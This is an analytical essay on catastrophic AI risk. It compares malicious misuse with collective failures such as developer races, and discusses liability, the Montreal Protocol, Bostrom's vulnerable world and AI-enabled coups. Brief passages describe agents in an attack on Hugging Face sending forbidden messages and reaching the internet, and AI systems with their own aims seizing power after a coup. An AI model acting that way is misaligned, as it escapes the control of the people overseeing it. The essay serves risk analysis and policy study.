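Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. OpenAI doesn't specify a comparison in its cyber levels, but under its wider policy it considers *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds given what other developers have already released. The choice of comparison matters when several companies release similar models. Suppose an attack has a 0.15% chance of success with no such model available and a 0.3% chance with one or more. If five companies release equally helpful models, withdrawing any one of them would not change the chance of success. Each company can therefore correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though the five models together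 have doubled the chance of success. Google DeepMind's comparison would attribute the full increase to each model.

A marginal comparison still makes sense for some decisions. A company that withheld its model while four others stayed on sale would lose customers without making anyone safer. But if all five reason this way, none of them will withhold its model, which is the same problem they faced with their tests.

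Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* identifies misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks as four areas of danger. It develops technical approaches to misuse and misalignment, and acknowledges structural risks without offering a plan for them. That is reasonable for a technical paper, since a company cannot use engineering to remove the pressure its competitors create, but it leaves structural risks for others to address.

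Of twelve published company safety policies, nine set conditions for halting the release of a model and eight set conditions for halting development, according to a METR count cited by Anterola and colleagues. Each policy applies only to the company that wrote it.

President Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A joint promise is better suited to managing a race between rivals than six separate policies, because each company can see what the others have accepted. But these commitments concern how each company supervises itself, and no court can enforce them. They do not assure a company that its rivals will slow down if it does.

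### Why a culprit makes the law's work easier

Prosecutors pursuing an attacker look for a defendant, evidence of intent and a causal link to the harm. A terrorist who plans an attack with a chatbot may leave messages, purchase records and a target list that provide all three. Prosecutors could charge Sarao over his spoofing, although he probably made little difference to the Flash Crash.

Causation is harder to show when many parties contribute. Courts often begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose five firms each cause 10 units of damage, and a hospital has to close if the total passes 30. If one firm had stopped, the total would still have been 40, so each firm can truthfully say that the hospital would have closed anyway, even though it would have stayed open if two had stopped.

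Lawmakers can choose a looser test, such as California's "materially contribute." New York's original law was stricter when another person came between the developer and the harm. It required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor, that the other person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced it. The amended law drops this test but still allows a large developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible, an argument that is always available in a collective failure.

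Courts have sometimes held companies liable without knowing which one caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. That approach requires a known product, a recognised injury and companies that can still pay. A gradual loss of political influence does not clearly meet any of these conditions, and damages after a catastrophe would come too late.

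A focus on intent can also protect careless companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, proposed to shield developers from liability for critical harm that they did not "intentionally or recklessly cause", if they published certain safety documents. A company that cut its testing to keep up with rivals and missed a danger it should have noticed would have been negligent, but could have escaped liability.

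California can fine a company for failing to publish a report without showing that anybody intended or suffered harm, so problems of proof do not fully explain the narrow scope of the state laws. The legislature could have required companies to report on slow or shared harms in the same way, but it mentioned only "malicious uses and malfunctions" when describing the dangers that concerned it. One practical reason for this focus is that a developer can test whether its model helps with a pathogen, but there is no agreed test for society's dependence on AI. Companies required to report on that dependence might therefore write vague reports.

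### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with a shared harm

Governments have controlled collective harm in other fields. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used some of these chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in refrigerators and spray cans. This was a commons risk because each country kept the benefit of using the chemicals, while the harm, including additional skin cancer, fell on the whole world.

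The treaty first covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries agreed to freeze production and consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by the end of the century. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. Negotiators also weighted each chemical by the damage it does to ozone. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8 compared with 1 for CFC-11, so a country that gave up 10 tonnes of CFC-11 could use 12.5 tonnes of CFC-113 instead. Later amendments replaced the cuts with a complete phase-out and added more chemicals.

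Countries report their figures every year, and a committee reviews countries that miss their targets. The committee usually starts with advice and financial help, but it can recommend the loss of treaty privileges. Developing countries received ten extra years, and a fund helped pay their costs from the early 1990s. Members also had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

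A trade ban can change the five firms' decision. Each firm still gains a net 1 by going ahead with the harmful product. Suppose every firm that joins an agreement refuses to trade with outsiders, which reduces each outsider's payoff by 0.4 and leaves the members' payoffs unchanged.

| Firms already in the agreement | Outsider's gain from going ahead | Outsider's loss of trade | Does another firm gain by joining? |
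|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | Yes |

Once three firms have joined, the other two do better by joining too. After all five have joined, a firm that left would gain 1 but lose 1.6. The hard part is getting the first three to join together. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

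Countries had reasons to join besides the trade ban. The US government estimated that the reduction in skin cancer would be worth far more to the United States than the cost of the controls, even if no other country acted. DuPont, the largest American producer, expected to sell substitutes. Poorer countries had support from the fund and extra time to comply. Every member state of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty, but these incentives make its success weaker evidence about a case like that of the five firms, where each party loses by acting alone.

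### How far the precedent carries over to AI

AI has no unit comparable to a tonne of CFC-11, which does about the same damage whoever makes it. Governments could limit the computing power companies use for training, the measure the state laws already use to define a frontier model. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time.

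A second difference is that manufacturers could switch to substitutes and keep their customers, since a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold. A company or government that wants the most capable AI system in the world cannot get the same advantage from a weaker one. The American and Chinese governments also see AI as a source of military and economic power, and neither saw spray cans that way.

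Cheating on an AI treaty would also be harder to detect than illegal CFC production. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising although countries reported almost no production. They could measure the gas in the air without anyone's permission, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then acted against illegal producers. A hidden training run releases nothing that spreads around the world, so a treaty would depend on inspections and on reliable records of where advanced chips have gone.

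Trade restrictions may be the most useful part of the Montreal Protocol precedent, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and AI developers everywhere want them. The United States already restricts exports of these chips to China. But under the Protocol, a country could escape the trade ban by accepting the limits. The American restrictions would give China a similar reason to join an agreement only if the United States offered to relax them in return. Amodei, for one, does not want them relaxed.

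A treaty on this model could address the race, because governments can identify the companies and count some of their computers. It is much less suited to the gradual loss of human influence. Governments would have to agree on which decisions people must keep making, then measure whether officials and managers were really making them. They would also need to limit many uses of AI that their own citizens and ministries want.

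## What the cases share and where they differ

Malicious actors and collective failures require different remedies. A treaty like the Montreal Protocol could not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, and arresting one person would not end the race between AI developers. The table compares the cases on the points that matter most when choosing a remedy.

| Case | Who intends serious harm? | Parties needed | Would stopping one party prevent it? | Speed of the harm | Warning | Can people reverse it? |
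|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Its leader and inner circle | One group | Yes | Minutes, after years of preparation | Murders, foul smells, an earlier sarin attack | Not the deaths |
| Biological attack with AI help (hypothetical) | A person or group | One | Yes, for that attack | Weeks or months if a disease spreads | Purchases, laboratory work, questions to an AI service | Not the deaths, though health services can slow the spread |
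| GTG-1002 espionage | Probably a state-sponsored group, which wanted secrets rather than deaths | One | Yes | Hours at each stage | Unusual activity in the AI company's accounts | Partly: victims can shut out intruders but cannot recall stolen data |
| Flash Crash | Probably nobody | Many traders | Perhaps for that crash, but not for later ones | Minutes | Few standing offers to buy | Largely |
| Race between AI developers | Nobody, as far as is known | Several companies or governments | Usually not | Years, possibly with a sudden end | Weaker safety promises, incidents in training | Yes, until a disaster happens |
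| Gradual loss of influence (hypothetical) | Nobody | Thousands of institutions | No | Years or decades | No agreed sign | Less easily as time passes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No person | One company running hundreds of agents | Yes | Days | Forbidden messages and internet access weeks earlier | Largely, apart from the copied data |

Whether someone intended the harm is a poor predictor of how fast it happens or whether it can be reversed. Nobody planned the Flash Crash, which took minutes, while Aum worked towards its attacks for years. Reversibility depends mostly on the kind of damage.

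The two pathways differ in who can see the warnings. Attackers hide their preparations, so the police have to connect clues such as land purchases, smells and mislabelled chemicals. In a collective failure, the warnings are often public. Anthropic announced in writing that it was dropping its commitment to pause. Its rivals and several governments could read the announcement, but no one had both the duty and the power to act on it.

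### Why the same effort has different results

Suppose a defender puts a barrier at each of four stages of an attack, and each barrier has a 30% chance of stopping the attacker. The attacker has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of getting past all four. Now suppose ten firms contribute to a shared harm, which occurs if at least five of them continue. Campaigners have a 30% chance of persuading each firm to stop. They must persuade at least six to prevent the harm, so it has a 95% chance of occurring.

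| Chance that each measure works | Attack passes four barriers | Harm occurs if campaigners approach ten firms separately | Harm occurs if one rule would bind all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 95% | 70% |
| 60% | 3% | 37% | 40% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% |

Four weak barriers are a fairly good defence against one attacker, who has to get past all of them. Preventing a collective failure can require every firm to stop, so if ten firms each receive a separate appeal with a 30% chance of working, there is almost no chance that all ten will stop. A single rule with a 30% chance of passing does better because it stops all ten at once. Separate appeals can do as well if each is likely to work, but that is unusual when a firm loses money by stopping alone.

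The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently and that each firm decides without regard to the others. In practice, a skilled group is more likely to get past every barrier, and one firm's withdrawal may encourage the others to withdraw too or may send its customers to them.

The 24% is also the chance that a single attack succeeds. If ten groups each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. Stopping one group would lower that only slightly, much as one firm's withdrawal does little to reduce a harm that many firms contribute to. If there are enough capable attackers, arresting them one at a time will therefore not solve the problem.

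### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventing it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

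Bostrom blames three features of the present world. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few, whom he calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | His example | Closest case |
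|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A few people can easily destroy a great deal | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Biological attack with AI help |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors gain from doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike leaves the attacker almost unharmed | Race between AI developers |
| Type-2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight harm | The same emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C | Gradual loss of influence |
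| Type-0 | People use a technology in good faith and it has a hidden danger | A physics experiment destroys the Earth | None fits well |

Bostrom himself gives the race to build very powerful AI as an example of a Type-2a danger. The other cases fit his types less closely. He reserves Type-0 for bad luck, in which people would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly qualify, because people at OpenAI had seen warnings.

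Whether an easily made weapon could devastate civilisation depends on how much damage one use does. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could make a disease that kills billions after one release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because groups like Aum would try it.

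He considers four responses. He thinks halting technological development everywhere would itself be a catastrophe, but that societies can delay the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the danger from weapons that anyone can make. Suppose a thousand people would use such a weapon, and the number of users needed to devastate civilisation is unknown but lies between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that a thousand users are enough is 75%. Halving the number of willing users to 500 lowers that chance only to about 67%.

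Motives matter more when only a few states have the capability. Bostrom notes that a safe first strike would be far less alarming between countries that get on as well as Finland and Sweden. When the contributors number in the billions, changing motives is again a weak remedy. He thinks a private gain of less than 1% of annual income might tempt half of humanity into a harmful act. Doubling people's altruism, so that the figure rose from 1% to 2%, would help only with technologies whose private gain fell between the two.

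That leaves two remedies, *preventive policing* and *global governance*. Preventive policing would let a state stop almost any highly illegal act before it happened, and is the main remedy for weapons that a few people can use. Global governance would make states cooperate even on matters of vital security, and is the main remedy when states or whole populations gain from doing harm. A pandemic weapon that anyone could make would require both, because one state that refused to watch its citizens would endanger every other state.

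### Objections to mass surveillance

Bostrom illustrates extreme preventive policing with the "freedom tag", a device everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, AI software looks for suspicious activity, and officers can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output in total.

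Bostrom does not recommend building such a surveillance system. He claims that it would be necessary if a weapon of this kind existed, and a commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often overlook this condition. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom himself raises the most serious objection, which is political. The same system would help a despot put down a rebellion or a majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs. A world government could be worse, because if the wrong people captured it, no other country would be left to show a better way.

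False accusations would also be common. Bostrom supposes that more than one person in a million might belong to the apocalyptic residual, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the software wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse 800,000, or a hundred for each real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might accept imprisoning people at that ratio after several cities had been destroyed, but it seems unlikely to accept it before then.

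Other critics question whether the danger exists. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions the assumption that technology must keep developing. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. The rarity of people who want a catastrophe is a weak reply if one of them could devastate civilisation alone, though a good one if it would take hundreds.

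Bostrom's best argument for acting early is that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread in days. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would create a ready-made tool for a dictator. He suggests designing it so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it.

Narrower measures have fewer of these drawbacks. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own machines, and some laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time. But they fit the present evidence better than watching everyone does, because the largest laboratory trial so far showed small and uncertain gains from AI.

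### Stopping misuse and limiting its damage

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, organise prevention around what they call the *Misuse Chain*. Someone acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the misuse causes harm by some route, and society responds. Each step offers different measures:

- *Capabilities*: developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, filter requests, check who their customers are and keep a model's files private. Governments can restrict other things an attacker needs, such as chemicals.
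- *Harm*: defenders can screen out fraudulent emails or repair software flaws before anyone exploits them.
- *Response*: courts can punish offenders, which may deter others.

Measures taken at an early step can help at a later one. For example, if a developer marks its model's text with a hidden statistical pattern, investigators may be able to trace a fraudulent message to its author, although another AI system might remove the pattern by rewording the text.

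Restrictions on capabilities also obstruct legitimate users, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell call the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. Suppose a service receives a million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people planning harm. A filter that blocks 90% of the harmful questions and 2% of the others stops 90 harmful questions and about 20,000 legitimate ones. That might be worthwhile to prevent a pandemic but not to prevent vandalism. Early filters were cruder. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 once refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell think such restrictions are justified if other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is great and the capability can be restricted in a targeted way.

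Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect restrictions on capabilities to weaken as AI becomes cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, twenty-nine organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3. As more organisations reach a given level of capability, one of them is more likely to release a model without safeguards.

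Bernardi and his co-authors therefore recommend *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They distinguish three kinds, which the example of a cyberattack on a power company illustrates:

- *Avoidance* makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements between countries to prosecute attackers.
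- *Defence* stops an attempt from doing its initial damage, for instance with AI tools that protect the company's network.
- *Remedy* limits what follows, for instance through backup equipment and plans for rapid repair.

If defence, remedy and restrictions on capabilities each halve the expected damage, together they reduce it to an eighth. If attackers then obtain a model without safeguards, the damage rises to a quarter of the original level, because defence and remedy still work. This remaining protection is the main attraction of adaptation. Adaptation also helps against unintended harm, since backup equipment maintains the power supply whatever caused the failure.

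Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not assess how well each would work. Adaptation can also be slow, and a new, fast-spreading disease might leave little time for remedy.

The paper's framework also covers unintended harm, including a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. But if institutions hand over their decisions a few at a time, it is hard to say when the initial harm occurs, and therefore when to move from defence to remedy.

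### Agreed limits, liability and inspection

Adaptation reduces the damage from a collective failure but does little to change the incentives behind it. An agreed limit changes those incentives, because nobody who complies has to fear that a rival is ignoring it. For the safe first strike scenario, Bostrom imagines a world authority that orders every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspects thoroughly enough to ensure that nobody rebuilds them.

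The Cold War shows how far real governments can be from such an agreement. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, and Bostrom puts the potential savings from disarming at more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Recognising a shared danger is not enough to produce an agreement when each side also sees the weapon as its protection, and the same may be true of AI.

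Negotiations also take time, because countries have to agree that they need a limit, settle its terms and set up an institution to enforce it. By the time one reluctant country joins, another may have changed its mind. If the danger became obvious only shortly before it was too late, governments would have to use whatever agreement they had already drafted.

*Liability* can work without an agreement between rivals. In the example of the five firms, each firm that goes ahead gains a net 1 and causes 8 of damage to the others. If a court makes it pay that 8 with probability r, its expected gain falls to 1 − 8r, which is negative when r is above 12.5%. Courts would not have to hold every firm liable, provided that those held liable paid in full.

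A catastrophe would probably cost more than any company could pay. If a firm goes bankrupt after paying 4, the probability r must be above 25% to deter it. If it can pay only 0.5, no probability is high enough. Lawmakers could address this by requiring insurance, so that a careless company would face higher premiums before anything went wrong. But insurers would struggle to set those premiums without past catastrophes to learn from, and even the largest insurers can go bankrupt.

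The more harm one cheat can do, the stricter inspections have to be. Bostrom points out that dangerous emissions take time to build up, so a state can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. If a rule bound the ten firms in the earlier example, four could break it without causing the harm. In a race with one winner, a single hidden training run might defeat the agreement. Verifying an agreement on the race would therefore be more like policing terrorism than regulating pollution.

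Inspecting for a gradual loss of influence is a different task, because an institution might keep its officials but follow every recommendation from its software. An auditor could test the officials by mixing faulty proposals in with the software's. If they approved nine out of ten of the faulty ones, their signatures would be weak evidence that they were reviewing proposals carefully. The test would not show whether officials still set the institution's goals, and governments might not want the results published.

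### Coups, careless releases and war

Some dangers require both a malicious actor and the cooperation of people who do not share that actor's aims. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to seize power. So far, anyone who wanted to take over a state has needed soldiers and officials to obey, or at least not to resist.

AI could change this even if everyone's views stayed the same. Suppose that a takeover fails if more than 30% of the people and systems that run the state refuse to take part, and that 40% of people would refuse. If people fill all the roles, the takeover fails. If obedient AI systems fill half of them, only 20% refuse and the takeover succeeds. A government that automated its offices only to save money could therefore make a later coup possible.

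Arresting the plotters in time would prevent a coup, as it would a terrorist attack. But each official who goes along with a coup faces the same problem as a firm in a collective failure, because refusing alone is dangerous and may achieve nothing. Prevention therefore has to make refusal easier as well as catch plotters. Developers could train a state's AI systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including its leaders. Courts and legislatures would then need a way to check that nobody had secretly removed this training.

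The *unilateralist's curse* is a case in which one party is enough but has no bad intent. It affects groups that share a goal but judge the evidence differently, and any of which can act alone. Suppose n research teams have a dangerous AI model, and each has an independent chance p of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one team publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each team independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one team, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. The decision therefore tends to fall to the most optimistic team, even if nearly everyone else has judged correctly. Something similar can happen when people disagree about secrecy. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy.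 According to Bostrom, Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

Punishing bad motives would not help here because none of the teams has them. A better remedy is for the teams to agree that none will publish unless at least three think publication is safe. With ten teams, this reduces the chance of a dangerous release from 40% to about 1%. Requiring all ten to agree would be safer but could block good research. If each team had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless and useful model, at least one would object 40% of the time.

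In war, the people who give the orders intend mass harm, but they may be responding to a situation that none of them wanted. Suppose a state expects to lose 100 if its rival strikes first, 10 if it strikes first itself and nothing if neither does. Striking first is then the better choice whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%. If both sides have submarines that would survive to retaliate, and the state would therefore lose 90 by striking first, that threshold rises to 90%. Two governments that both prefer peace could therefore fight a nuclear war out of fear if they lack such submarines, but probably not if they have them.

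AI that could track submarines would move states from the second situation towards the first. Replacing an aggressive leader would help in either situation. But protecting submarines, or agreeing not to develop ways of tracking them, would reduce the danger whoever was in charge.

### How each pathway feeds the other

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) traces connections between terrorism and the wider rivalry among states. It covers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. In 2024, 61 conflicts involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

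Such wars can give terrorists skills that a manual or a chatbot cannot fully teach, because people who fight in them learn to use weapons under real conditions and to evade countermeasures. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training. But attacks were already increasing before then, so we cannot infer from these figures that the training caused the increase.

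The skills that people have brought home so far are also human skills, not knowledge of AI. In a biological attack, they would help more with delivering a weapon or avoiding the police than with growing the organism, the step where Aum probably failed. Kempkey and colleagues judge that conflicts of this kind are likely to make catastrophic terrorist attempts more successful, but unlikely to increase their number through this transfer of skills.

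AI advice could affect both, because plotters can get it without confiding in anyone. The paper finds little evidence so far that AI has substantially improved the results of real attacks.

Small wars can also grow into large ones. To estimate how often, the paper multiplies the rate of smaller conflicts by the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that begin to escalate, and the share of escalations that nobody calms. Suppose 60 conflicts start each year, rival great powers join 10% of them, 5% of those escalate and diplomats calm nine out of ten escalations. The result is

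60 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.03

or one great-power war every 33 years or so. If faster weapons left less time for talks and diplomats calmed only eight out of ten, the rate would double. AI could do this without any government wanting a larger war, although it might also help diplomats to manage crises.

Kempkey and her co-authors are confident about the direction of these effects but not their size, and their conclusions depend on armed groups getting access to sufficiently capable AI. They warn that the spread of AI appears in several of their pathways, so adding the results together could count the same cause more than once. The paper is therefore better evidence that small wars deserve attention than that they matter as much as rivalry between great powers.

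Malicious acts can in turn worsen collective failures. After a serious attack, governments might put AI into intelligence and command roles before testing it properly. Kempkey and her co-authors describe similar pressure during wars, when delay can do more harm than a mistake, but they consider its contribution to a loss of control over AI the most speculative part of their work. A coup could also contribute to a loss of control. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use people to control them, which would make it easier for systems with aims of their own to take power instead.

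### When remedies work against each other

Restricting dangerous AI to a few trusted organisations is an obvious defence against misuse. If each company holding a dangerous model had a 1% chance per year of losing its files to thieves, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 39% with fifty companies and about 2% with two. But having fewer companies also makes it easier for someone to gain control of them all, and so of all the AI of that kind, including whatever obedient systems a coup required.

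Shared control can reduce this conflict. If a ruler needs the consent of three guardians to misuse the system, and has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each one, the chance of corrupting all three is 0.1%. The benefit disappears if the ruler appoints all three. Shared control also slows decisions, which is a disadvantage when an attack spreads in hours.

Export controls create a different conflict. Anderljung and Hazell describe the October 2022 US limits on AI chip exports to China as partly a measure against misuse, including surveillance and other human rights abuses. If the United States relaxed those limits to persuade China to join an agreement on the AI race, some of the chips could be used for surveillance.

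Liability can discourage companies from testing for dangers if courts treat a company more harshly for a danger it knew about. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by requiring the tests and treating a failure to test as negligence. They could also protect employees who report dangers, which would help against both reckless companies and planned coups.

Warnings can spread the danger too. Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering an easy way to make a nuclear bomb. Few of Szilard's colleagues will stop publishing unless he explains why they should, but his explanation would teach more people how to make the bomb. An AI company that finds a new route to a biological weapon faces the same choice. It could give the details only to a government laboratory and tell its rivals which tests to run, but the rivals would have to trust a warning they could not check.

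Some remedies avoid most of these conflicts. Spare hospital capacity, disease monitoring and backup power help after an attack or an accident without giving anyone much new power over others. They would make little difference to a race between AI developers, though they might give people more time to recover if the race ended badly.
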